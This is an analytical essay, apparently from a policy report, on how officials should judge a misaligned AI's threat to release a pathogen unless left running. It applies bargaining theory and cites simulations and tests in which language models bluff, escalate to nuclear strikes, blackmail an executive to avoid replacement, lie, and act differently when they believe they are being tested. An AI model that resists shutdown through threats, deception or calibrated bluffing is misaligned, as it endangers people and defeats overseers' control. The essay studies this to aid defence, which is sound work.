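The size of the stake depends on how many more bargains the AI expects and how much worse it would do in each. Suppose that after every bargain there is a chance δ of another, and that a known bluffer gets L less from each one. The next bargain then adds δ × L to the expected loss, the one after it δ² × L, and so on, which comes to L × δ / (1 − δ) in total. If a successful bluff brings G now, and c is the chance that officials go ahead anyway, a single bluff pays when

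(1 − c) × G > c × L × δ / (1 − δ)

An impatient AI, which cares less about later gains, behaves as if δ were lower.

In the first worked example, where G was 0.8 and c was 60%, a stake of about 0.53 was enough to stop a weak AI from bluffing. Suppose the AI would lose 0.1 in each later bargain if it had a reputation for bluffing.

| Chance of another bargain each time (δ) | Further bargains expected | Reputation stake | Does bluffing pay? |
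|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 | No |
| 80% | 4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Bluffing is not worthwhile for the AI if δ is above about 84%, meaning it expects more than five further bargains, and the people it will face in them know about the bluff. If only half of them know, the stake in the first row falls to 0.45 and bluffing becomes worthwhile again. A government that keeps a failed bluff secret therefore reduces what the AI stands to lose from the next one.

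A stake above 1.02 would be more dangerous, since even the weak AI would then release the pathogen if defied. For its stake to be that large at 0.1 per bargain, the AI would have to expect more than ten further bargains even after a release. A government that had just suffered a pandemic might never bargain with it again. Reputation is therefore more likely to discourage an AI from bluffing than to push it into a release.

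In a last bargain, δ and the stake are both zero, so the AI has no reputation to protect. If both sides know in advance which bargain will be the last, the AI also gains nothing by protecting its reputation in the bargain before, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first. This unravelling is less complete when officials are unsure which type of AI they face, because they would still learn something from an early retreat.

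Reputation gives even less reason to believe the AI's threat in the hypothetical case than in an ordinary last bargain. If officials defy the AI, they shut it down, so it will not be running when anyone remembers the bluff. If they give in, they never find out that it was bluffing. Either way, the AI never suffers the consequences of a failed bluff, however many bargains it might have had ahead of it. A state that backs down over an island still exists the following year to suffer them, as would an AI that threatened a release to obtain a data centre and failed. On reputation alone, a threat over something small therefore deserves more belief than a threat to prevent shutdown, which is the reverse of what Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence suggested.

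### Whether states remember

The stake also depends on whether anyone draws conclusions from a retreat. Schelling thought a state's commitments were linked, so that weakness in one place would invite challenges elsewhere. Several later scholars looked for evidence of this and found little. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) summarise this research in *Revisiting Reputation* before arguing against it.

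Jonathan Mercer, drawing on psychology, argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances and its firmness to character. On this view, a state can earn a reputation for resolve, but its adversaries won't conclude that it lacks resolve because it retreated. Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and American decisions in the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers predicted what an opponent would do from its record of backing down. Mercer and Press both thought that power and the interests at stake explained crises much better than reputation did.

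Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that these scholars looked for the effect of reputation too late, after a crisis had begun. Observers infer from a retreat that a state cares little about the issue or finds fighting very costly. They then include this in their estimate of the state's interests and may never mention the retreat again. Leaders talk mostly about new information during a crisis, so the effect should appear earlier, in the decision whether to start a dispute. For example, a historian who read only the records from after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 would have missed that its foreign minister had earlier reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force.

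To test the argument, they used data on militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001 and counted a state as having backed down if it yielded without using force. After controlling for power, geography, alliances and how many disputes a state had recently been in, they found that a state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. When they excluded challenges from the country it had yielded to, the increase was about 60%, so other countries also seem to learn from a state's yielding, though less. Yielding on one issue had less effect on challenges over another. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over something else had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

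States do not back down at random, so some of this pattern may reflect weaknesses that the controls miss. It is still better evidence than the lack of any mention of reputation in the records of a crisis. A critic replying in War on the Rocks denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another, but agreed that its record probably influences potential adversaries. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much a state's conduct in one dispute affects its reputation in others.

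For an analyst, what the AI believes about reputation matters more than who is right. A sender that believes a failed bluff will hurt it later has a reason not to bluff, even if the belief is false. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that leaders care about their reputations. When Cambodia seized an American container ship in 1975, for example, the Ford administration responded aggressively to show resolve after Vietnam.

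### The government's reputation

The government also has a reputation to protect. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, asked why states so often fail when they threaten much weaker ones. He argued that a target that gives in damages its reputation and may face more demands, so it can have good reason to resist a demand it could otherwise accept. A challenger could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong challengers tend to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, so they offer too little.

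Sechser's example in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, a new border near Leningrad and islands in the Gulf of Finland. Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and kept asking whether the Finns would perhaps give up this island. The Finns realised that the Soviets were trying to find out how much they would concede, and refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union attacked, lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers, and gained more territory than it had first demanded.

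A later study, *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018), supports the general argument. It examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that threats succeed more often when the challenger has limited ability to make new ones. A misaligned AI that stays running has no obvious limit of this kind.

If the AI knows that officials have this reason to resist, it should expect a bluff to fail more often. Suppose the chance of officials going ahead rises from 60% to 80%. The stake needed to stop a weak AI from bluffing then falls from 0.53 to 0.2. If each further bargain adds 0.1 to the stake, two are enough instead of more than five. Any threat the AI does make is therefore better evidence of resolve. But officials also defy resolved AIs more often, so at the 20% prior that the AI is resolved, the chance of a release rises from 12% to 16%.

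This assumes the AI judges the government correctly. If powerful AIs make the same mistake as Sechser's powerful states, they will threaten governments that were always going to resist. A bold threat may then show only that the AI expected officials to give in.

### Copies and successors

A reputation can outlast the shutdown of one AI if something the AI cares about inherits it. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports growing agreement that states' reputations attach both to countries and to individual leaders. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had backed down was about as likely to be challenged after the responsible leader left office as before.

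Officials have more reason to judge one copy of an AI by another's behavior than to judge a new leader by the last one, who was a different person. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how likely it is to give each possible response to a given input. Two copies with the same weights are therefore equally likely to back down in exactly the same situation, so if one bluffs, officials learn something about the other.

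How much officials have learned depends on why the first copy did nothing. On the usual figures, there is a 50% chance that the copy has a weapon and a 20% chance that it is resolved. If officials shut it down, there is a 90% chance that no release follows, which includes a 10% chance that the copy is resolved but has no weapon. Seeing no release therefore lowers the estimate that the shared weights produce a resolved AI from 20% to about 11% (10/90). The estimate would fall to zero only if officials knew that the copy had a weapon and that identical copies always act alike.

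Identical copies of an AI do not always act alike. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to recommend actions in nuclear crises. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a new order each time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation.

The same model can act very differently in different circumstances. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), models advised on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a nuclear strike in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Copies of a misaligned AI would differ in their instructions, memories and recent experience, so if one copy backs down, that is good evidence that others would too only if they are in a similar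 position.

Officials who hold the AI's weights can put many more copies through a simulation of the same crisis and count how often the copies back down, which nobody can do with a foreign leader. A copy that suspected a test might behave differently, but officials would still learn more from a hundred runs than from the one retreat they saw.

Shared weights can give an AI a stake in its reputation even when it faces shutdown. A copy about to be shut down might avoid bluffing so that officials will believe threats other copies make later. But if officials judge the copies by one another's behavior, they also have a reason to shut them all down together. An AI that expects this would expect no copy to be left to use the reputation. Its stake is large only if it expects some copies to survive, for instance because they run in another country, and expects those copies to share its goals and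 make threats of their own.

A misaligned model has little reason to protect the credibility of a retrained successor, because developers would retrain it precisely to change what it wants. Officials cannot assume that the old version's record does or does not apply to the new one, since a model's family is not much of a guide to how a particular version will act. The models in the simulation described below behaved much as earlier models from the same companies had in a previous study. But in Touchent's game, played in English with neither side ahead, three Claude models from neighbouring releases chose a strike in 93%, 33% and 0% of runs.

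### A simulated nuclear crisis

The closest evidence on how AI systems handle a reputation comes from a simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

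On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 125 was nuclear signalling, 450 was the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 was all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions, not the scores.

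Claude's signals were accurate when little was at stake and much less so later on:

| Level of escalation | Did what it signalled | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The third column counts bluffs in the usual sense, and there were almost none above the lowest level. Claude's signals there were closer to a minimum for what it then did. An opponent that trusted its record from the quiet early turns would have been unprepared for what came next, and Payne found that opponents did not adjust even though the pattern was in the history they could see. An AI's record of keeping small promises may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do in a grave crisis, and relying on that record can lead others to underestimate how far the AI will go.

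GPT-5.2 had a different record. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against the other models, but when there was a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of the games.

One game against Gemini shows the change. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 signalled 175 and chose 175. On turn 18, it signalled 350 but chose only 80. On turn 19, with the deadline close, it signalled 725 and chose 725, a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes that it described as limited to military targets. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of signalling more than it did. The simulation's accident rule, which sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one, then raised the strike to 1,000, an all-out nuclear war that GPT-5.2 had not chosen.

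Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether the model intended it. The signal on turn 19 was honest, but Gemini could not see it before moving. Whether or not the model intended it, the behaviour fits the repeated-game condition, in which a reputation loses its value as the last bargain approaches. An AI facing shutdown also has a deadline, so officials should not be very reassured that it has always backed down before.

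The models also mentioned credibility often, Claude about nine times a game. This may not show that AI systems care about their reputations without being told to, because Payne's instructions raised the subject. They described one leader as image-conscious and concerned with credibility, and the other as concerned with prestige, and they required the models to rate their opponent's credibility every turn. Each model kept its own style whichever leader it played, so the roles do not explain the differences between the models, but they could explain why all three mentioned credibility at all.

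Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in every finding. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. None of the three models he tested was known to be misaligned, and newer models have replaced them. A model that loses a game also does not get shut down. The scoring may have affected the results too, because the side that escalated further gained territory, which would reward a model for doing more than it had announced.

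In *Age of LLM* (2026), a similar war game, language models play against each other, and most games end in a nuclear launch. The paper first interpreted this as a failure of deterrence, then withdrew the claim because the game's rules resolved launches in secret, which largely explained the result.

No study published by September 2026 appears to have repeated Payne's comparison of signals with actions. Touchent tested GPT-5.2 again and found that it launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of the game. That fits how it behaved near deadlines, but every run covered only the final round, without a longer game for comparison. Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, but they asked separate questions with no history between them, so the model had no reputation to gain or lose.

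## Deciding when words alone should change beliefs

An AI that risks nothing by making a threat can make one whether or not it has the resolve to carry it out, which is why the message in the hypothetical case left the officials' estimate at 20%. The political scientist Anne Sartori argues that words can carry information only if senders who lack resolve have some reason to admit it. Her review appears in *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a set of responses to a book on diplomacy by Robert Trager.

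Even when talking is free, an AI may decide not to bluff because of how the government would react. Trager (2016) explains in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* that a free message is still costless in the technical sense if it leads someone else to take $100 from the sender, whereas a signal that costs $100 to send is costly.

### Partly shared interests

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a listener can learn something from free messages if the two sides want roughly the same thing. In their standard example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. The listener wants to choose a response that matches the number, while the sender wants a response that is higher than the number by a fixed amount, called the bias.

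Suppose an AI knows how dangerous a fault at one of its sites is. Officials choose what share of the technicians to withdraw, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and want the share to match the danger. The AI would like the share to be 0.1 higher, because it prefers fewer people near its machines but needs some to keep the machines running.

The officials can't rely on an exact figure. If they took the AI's number at face value, it would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. If they learned to subtract 0.1, it would add more. But they can rely on a coarser message that says only whether the danger is low or high. Call the cut-off between the two x. On hearing "low", officials choose the middle of the lower range, x/2, and on hearing "high" they choose (1 + x)/2. An AI exactly at the cut-off must find the two responses equally good, so the response it wants, x plus the bias b, has to lie halfway between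 them:

x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

which simplifies to x = ½ − 2b. A bias of 0.1 gives a cut-off of 0.3 and responses of 0.15 and 0.65. If the danger is really 0.2, the AI wants a response of 0.3. Saying "low" gets it 0.15 and saying "high" gets it 0.65, which is much further off, so it tells the truth. These two words reduce the officials' average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, or by 63%.

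With a bias of 0.05, three messages are possible. At 0.25, the two-message cut-off falls to zero, so the AI would say "high" whatever the danger was, and officials would learn nothing. Even with a small bias, another equilibrium always exists in which officials ignore the AI and it has no reason to say anything meaningful.

The AI's bias about its own shutdown is far too large for its words alone to be informative. It wants to keep running whether or not it would release the pathogen, and it always prefers a more generous response. But an AI that would back down strongly wants to avoid an accidental release, which lowers its payoff by 1.02 in the first worked example, and the government wants to avoid one too. Officials might therefore believe a warning about a fault while giving no weight to a threat in the same message.

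Whether officials should believe the AI's warning of an accident depends on whether exaggerating it would hurt the AI. If they respond only by postponing the shutdown, the AI will always have a reason to give a warning. If they respond by sending in medical teams and sealing off the site, the AI gains much less from a false alarm. So officials can make the AI's warnings more informative by choosing responses that deal with the accident but otherwise do little to benefit the AI.

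### A reputation for honesty

Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) treats diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet repeatedly in different disputes. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while and is less likely to get what it wants. A state can therefore benefit from admitting that it won't fight over a minor issue, so that others will believe it over a major one.

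Trager gives the example of President Johnson in 1968. If he had threatened to act over Czechoslovakia without meaning it, the United States might have gained a reputation for bluffing, and its stance on Berlin would have been less credible.

This reputation is for honesty rather than resolve. A state that openly gives way may look weak on that issue, but it keeps its reputation for honesty. An analyst can therefore look for times when the AI admitted that it couldn't or wouldn't do something, even though a lie would have helped it. A few such admissions would be better evidence than a long record of accurate statements on matters it had no reason to lie about.

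The repeated-game condition is hard to meet for an AI facing shutdown. Even an AI with an honest record might decide to use its reputation to make this one lie believable.

### Giving up one demand to win another

An AI that wants several things from the government can make one demand more believable by dropping another. Kennedy did something similar when he told Khrushchev in 1961, "We are not now talking about Laos." He wanted Khrushchev to understand that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin.

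In the draft article *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2010) works out when this is convincing. In his example, a sender and a target disagree about two issues. The sender has a 60% chance of caring about each one enough to fight for it. Its payoff is 50 from peace with everything it wants and 20 from war. It loses 35 if it doesn't get its way on an issue it would fight for, and 5 on an issue it wouldn't.

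If the sender says that only one issue is worth fighting for, the target gives way on that issue and keeps the other. If the sender says that both are, the target concedes both 64% of the time and otherwise concedes neither. The sender's expected payoffs follow from these numbers:

| What the sender would really fight for | Claims one issue | Claims both |
|---|---|---|
| One issue | 45 | 39.2 |
| Both issues | 20 | 39.2 |
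| Neither | 45 | 46.4 |

A sender that would fight for only one issue does best to claim only that one, because claiming both could cause a war and lose it the issue it cares about. Senders that would fight for neither prefer to claim both, so nobody makes a single claim falsely, and a target that hears one can raise its belief that the sender would fight for that issue from 60% to 100%. Bluffers make the double claim too, but hearing it still raises the target's belief that the sender would fight unless it got both, from 36% to 69%.

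This depends heavily on how the target responds to the larger demand. A sender that would fight for neither issue gains only 1.4 by claiming both. If the target conceded both issues less than half the time, that sender would do better by claiming only one, and the single claim would no longer be proof. A government could easily be that reluctant to grant an AI two large demands.

An AI could also invent a demand in order to drop it. It might ask for a second data centre that it didn't want, then say it would settle for being left running. Officials need evidence from before the crisis that the AI wanted the data centre if they are to give the concession any weight. In the hypothetical case, the AI makes only one demand, so it has made no such concession.

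### Refusing a compromise

In his later book, Trager argues that a large demand can also show resolve, because a sender that insists on it may lose a compromise it would have liked. In 1859, Austria rejected a proposal that it and Piedmont-Sardinia both withdraw their forces, and insisted that the Piedmontese withdraw first. Foreign diplomats already knew what Austria wanted, but they learned from the refusal that it would fight rather than settle for less.

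Officials could learn something similar by offering to keep the AI running in a restricted form. In the first worked example, a weak AI that refused and was mistaken for a resolved one would expect a payoff of 0.32, or 40% of what it would get from full operation. A resolved AI that refused would expect 1.38, or 46% of its value for full operation. If the restricted form is worth less than 40% of full operation, both types refuse it, and if it is worth more than 46%, both accept. A refusal distinguishes the two types only between those values, and officials would need luck to make an offer in so narrow a range.

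The AI must also expect officials to honour the offer. A weak AI that accepted would reveal its weakness, and officials could then shut it down completely. Maddux and colleagues include a historical case of the same problem from Trager, who argues that Britain's concessions in 1938 led German leaders to infer that it would concede more.

Brian Rathbun, another reviewer in the roundtable, doubts that a large demand should carry any risk between rational states. The target could ignore it and make a counter-offer, so he attributes the risk to human outrage. Trager replies that if only the full demand will prevent war, a partial concession just weakens the target, which would do better to seek protection or strike first. This reply fits the AI case fairly well, because an AI that convinced officials that only full operation would satisfy it would also give them a reason to move against it quickly.

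A third mechanism is damage to the wider relationship. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat over one issue can damage relations on others, so a less resolved state has a reason not to make it. A trusted AI that made a threat would similarly damage its relationship with officials by giving up its cover, but an AI that officials already plan to shut down has little relationship left to damage.

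### What diplomats learned from talking

Trager has evidence that officials draw conclusions from conversation. He coded the inferences that British officials recorded about other powers over roughly the sixty years before the First World War. About half came from diplomatic encounters. Sartori warns that diplomats write partly to persuade and impress their colleagues, so the documents may not show what changed their minds. The documents also can't show how often the conclusions were right.

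Todd Hall, also writing in the roundtable, points out that these diplomats shared rules and expectations built up over generations. The theory might not hold for players who don't agree on what game they are playing, as was the case at first with the Bolsheviks. An AI may have read every dispatch in the British archive, but officials have no history with it from which to learn what it means by "final" or "grave". A firm phrase that an ambassador would have chosen with care could just be the AI's usual way of writing.

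### Why a private threat can work without being believed

An AI that sends its threat privately gives up any credibility a public audience would add. But Kurizaki (2007) shows in *Efficient Secrecy* that a private threat of limited credibility can be as effective as a fully credible public one. He models a crisis in which both sides have a domestic audience. Secrecy protects the target's leaders from being punished by their audience if they give in, so they can give in to a threat they only partly believe.

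In the first worked example, suppose that giving in publicly would lower the government's payoff by 0.2 and giving in privately would not lower it at all. If officials are certain that the AI is resolved, they hold back 20% of the time when the threat is public and 40% when it is private. With a private threat, they hold back 20% of the time if they are only about 71% sure that the AI is resolved.

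Officials who are more willing to give in to a private message should therefore check whether they have learned anything about the AI. They may be more willing only because nobody would find out. Public threats can mislead them in the same way. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, find that public commitments can make war less likely when resolved and unresolved leaders make the same commitment. The other side learns nothing about which type of leader it faces, but it makes a better offer because the commitment has made a poor one harder for the leader to accept.

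People find private threats somewhat credible. In a survey experiment with 1,203 American citizens, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* found that both public and private threats made a country seem more likely to stand firm. Public threats did so more than private ones, though the effects were small.

### If lying itself is costly

Some senders may dislike lying, even when nobody would catch them. The economist Navin Kartik studied such senders in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Earlier theories mostly assumed either that a sender could lie freely or that it could withhold information but not lie, and Kartik studied cases between these two. His earlier paper, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003), combined free messages with ones that were costly to falsify. As that cost shrank, the results came arbitrarily close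 to those of pure cheap talk.

A cost of lying would give a resolved AI an ideal signal, because only bluffers would incur it. In the first worked example, a weak AI gains 0.32 by passing for resolved, so a lying cost of 0.32 would be enough to make the bare statement "I will release it" completely reliable.

A smaller cost of lying would deter some bluffs. If lying costs a weak AI 0.1, it is willing to bluff only some of the time when officials hold back 12.5% of the time, because 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. Under the government's rule from that example, officials must then believe that an AI making the threat has a 53% chance of being resolved, well up from 20%. But if the government's cost of conflict is 1 instead of 0.4, to allow for a worse weapon, the same aversion to lying raises the estimate only to 26%, because a government that fears conflict more will hold back at a lower estimate, which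 leaves more room for bluffing.

Developers train their models to be honest, and some of that honesty might survive in a misaligned model. Its goals could be wrong in one respect while its habits stayed much as the developer intended. But the hypothetical AI was working against its operators when they caught it, and it had presumably misled them despite any honesty it had left.

Experiments that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025 give further reason for doubt. Models acted as email agents for fictional companies, and in one run Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to an executive's wife about his affair, posing as an automated security system and citing a nonexistent company policy. Anthropic had trained the model to be honest, but it still lied when lying served its plan.

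A model that avoids outright lies could still bluff by using true sentences to leave a false impression. In another run, the same model hinted at what it knew about the executive and warned him of unpredictable consequences. It wrote in its reasoning that this kept "plausible deniability". Officials can ask an AI directly whether it has a usable weapon and whether it would release it. If they have reason to think the AI dislikes lying, an evasive answer lowers the odds that it would release one. Otherwise, they learn very little from its answer.

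Officials who can run copies of the AI in simulations could also measure its honesty by counting how often the copies lie when they would gain from lying and officials already know the truth.

### How officials have judged anonymous threats

Governments have long received messages from people who claim to have nuclear or biological weapons. The US government asks specialists whether the weapon could exist and work as the message describes (technical feasibility), whether this sender could obtain and use it (operational practicality), and whether the sender seems willing to go through with it (behavioural resolve). The first two questions together cover what this analysis calls ability, and the third covers what it calls resolve.

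Nearly all such threats have proved to be hoaxes. None of the nuclear threats that American officials are publicly known to have assessed since the 1970s involved a real bomb, and the great majority of letters claiming to contain a dangerous biological agent contained nothing harmful. Counts differ in what they include, so the general pattern is more reliable than any exact percentage. The theory would predict this pattern, since an anonymous letter is very easy to send and its writer risks little if nobody traces it.

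How far this record applies to an AI depends on what officials know about the sender. If an unsigned message only claims to come from an AI, it belongs with the other anonymous threats, and its most likely author is a human hoaxer. In the hypothetical case, officials know the AI sent the message, and specialists who have examined this AI put the chance of a usable weapon at 50%. Lowering that estimate because most hoaxers in the record had no weapon would replace evidence about this AI with evidence about other senders. The record also includes too few people with a real weapon to show how many would have backed down.

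The behavioural question is the hardest to transfer to AI. An assessor can check a person's letter for signs of planning, grievance or agitation, and compare it with letters from people who went on to act. A language model can write calmly or desperately on request, and nobody has a collection of AI threats that were later carried out.

### Blackmail in simulated tests

The best evidence on how readily AI systems make threats comes from the same Anthropic experiments. A model handled a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, the model had instructions to promote American interests, and the company was moving away from that goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of 100 runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

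The threat of replacement alone was enough to make some models resort to blackmail. When the researchers removed the conflict over goals and told the model that its replacement would have the same priorities, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 almost never did. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat to the model.

These rates come from a setting built to produce blackmail. The researchers closed off the alternatives, for example by implying that honest persuasion had failed and that the rest of the board was out of reach. They also revised the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved more often. The models therefore had few other options, and an AI facing shutdown is in much the same position, so the tests are more relevant here than to ordinary use.

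However, they provide considerable evidence of how often models make threats but almost none of resolve, because they do not measure how often a model would carry out a threat after the executive refused. Exposing an affair would also have harmed the model very little compared with how much releasing a pathogen might harm an AI.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it said it was a test. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the researchers do not treat these statements as its true beliefs. But the gap makes a low blackmail rate difficult to interpret. Newer Claude models have reportedly blackmailed far less often in similar tests. Better training may explain this, or the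 models may recognise a scenario that Anthropic has made public.

When Anthropic published the results, it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. A milder case followed in February 2026. A volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib said that an AI agent published a blog post attacking him after he rejected its code. The agent seems not to have threatened him first, so the episode isn't evidence about whether an agent's threats are bluffs. It was also unclear how much the agent's human operator had contributed.

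### When threats become common

The more readily weak AIs make threats, the less officials can learn from one. Suppose a resolved AI facing shutdown always threatens a release, and officials initially put the chance that the AI is resolved at 20%. Purely for illustration, the table uses four blackmail rates for Claude Opus 4 from the Anthropic tests as the rate at which an AI that would back down makes the threat anyway.

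| Test condition | Rate of threats by a weak AI | Belief that the AI is resolved, after a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 96% | 21% |
| Model said the situation was real | 55% | 31% |
| Main version, with instructions forbidding such behaviour | 37% | 40% |
| Model said it was in a test | 6.5% | 79% |

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 AIs would make real threats. If 96% of the other 800 made empty ones, officials would receive 768 empty threats along with the 200 real ones, and a threat would be almost worthless as evidence. If only 6.5% did, there would be 52 empty threats, and officials would have good reason to worry about every threat they received.

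The lower rates of bluffing can last only if something other than strategy restrains the weak AIs, such as training or an aversion to lying. Otherwise, weak AIs would bluff more often once they saw officials believing 79% of threats, as in the earlier examples.

Training that discourages threats can make the remaining ones more credible if it restrains weak AIs more than resolved ones. If it halves the rate of threats from both, the likelihood ratio stays the same and officials receive fewer threats. Officials can also misjudge a threat by relying too much on test results. If an AI makes empty threats 6.5% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 55% when it thinks the situation is real, officials who rely on the test figure will put the chance that it is resolved at 79% when they should put it at 31%.

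## Judging whether giving in would prevent the release

Officials who are convinced that an AI would release a pathogen if shut down may still do better to shut it down. Giving in is worthwhile only if it makes a release less likely, and evidence that the AI would punish a refusal may not help them predict what it would do if they gave in.

### The compliance rule

Officials need to estimate the chance of a release if they refuse the demand and the chance if they obey it. They should concede only if

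(chance if refused − chance if obeyed) × loss from a release > cost of conceding

The table takes the loss from a release as 100, in arbitrary units, and the cost of conceding as 10.

| Situation | Chance if refused | Chance if obeyed | Expected loss avoided by conceding | Concede? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI would probably keep its promise | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | Yes |
| The AI's promise is nearly worthless | 0.3 | 0.25 | 5 | No |
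| The same AI has an automatic release device | 0.6 | 0.55 | 5 | No |

The threat is equally believable in the first two rows, but in the second most of the danger remains even if officials obey. In the third, the AI has installed a device that makes a release more likely if officials shut the AI down, but that could also go off by accident if they don't. This makes the threat twice as believable but gives officials no more reason to give in. If the device could never go off by accident, the chance of a release would rise to 0.6 if officials refused but stay at 0.25 if they gave in, so giving in would avoid a loss of 35.

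An analyst should ask whether each new piece of evidence changes the chance of a release if officials refuse, the chance if they give in, or both. Evidence that the AI badly wants to keep running mainly raises the first. Evidence that it wants people dead for some other reason raises both. Proof that it has a usable weapon multiplies both by the same factor, so it widens the gap between them.

In the hypothetical case, the chance that a shutdown leads to a release starts at 10%. Even if the AI were certain to keep its promise, conceding would avoid an expected loss of only 10, which is no more than the loss from conceding.

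These figures may understate how bad a pandemic would be. With a loss of 1,000, the gap of 0.05 in the second row would mean that conceding reduces the expected loss by 50, and officials should concede. A terrible enough weapon can therefore justify giving in to an AI that will probably break its word. But if a release is equally likely either way, the size of the loss is no reason to concede, and if conceding would make a release more likely, a larger loss is a stronger reason to refuse. The harm from conceding may also be far more than 10 if it includes permanently losing control of the AI.

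The rule covers only one demand. Suppose each concession brings a 50% chance of another demand, and meeting that one causes the same loss. The expected loss from always giving in is then 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 in total, which cancels the whole benefit in the first row. Officials could refuse a later demand, but the AI might be more dangerous by then.

### Why a believable threat can come with a doubtful promise

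Pauly argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) that political scientists have paid much more attention to threats than to the assurances that go with them. He develops the argument in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), where he notes that stronger states succeeded only 36% of the time when they tried to compel a change in behaviour. He then looks at what the targets believed, because that figure alone doesn't show that weak assurances caused the failures.

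Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He saw no way to end the sanctions by complying, so he stopped trying to comply. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 led Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, to ask for assurances that he would not be attacked after disarming. He gave up his nuclear programme only after Britain and the United States had worked to convince him.

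Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma: what a coercer does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less so. He gives several reasons why punishment might follow even when the target complies, and most of them could apply to an AI:

- The coercer may be insincere and use the negotiations to prepare an attack. An AI that wants time to secure its position has an obvious reason to do this.
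- It may attach several demands to one punishment. If an AI threatens a release over its shutdown, its access to hardware and the treatment of its copies, meeting one demand may not remove the danger.
- It may not control everyone who can carry out the punishment. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British fort, but his Native allies, who felt cheated of their spoils, attacked the retreating column. An AI may have accomplices or copies that do not feel bound by its bargain.
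- It may learn something from the concession. An AI that sees officials give in learns how frightened they are, and may ask for more.

Threats sometimes work without much assurance. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 under severe military threats, even though nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly finds that targets accept a greater risk of being punished even if they comply when the punishment would be worse, as the compliance rule would suggest.

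Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested part of this with a survey experiment on 1,028 Americans in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. Participants read that China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

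On five-point scales, Chinese superiority raised participants' belief in the threat by about 0.4 and lowered their belief in the assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.3 without lowering belief in the threat, and it made participants about 13% less willing to resist.

Greater power still helped China overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. Cebul and colleagues point out that the effect could reverse when a threat is already highly credible, since more power then adds little credibility. An AI that has demonstrated its weapon may be in that position. It would also have no record of restraint after concessions, unless it had made such bargains before.

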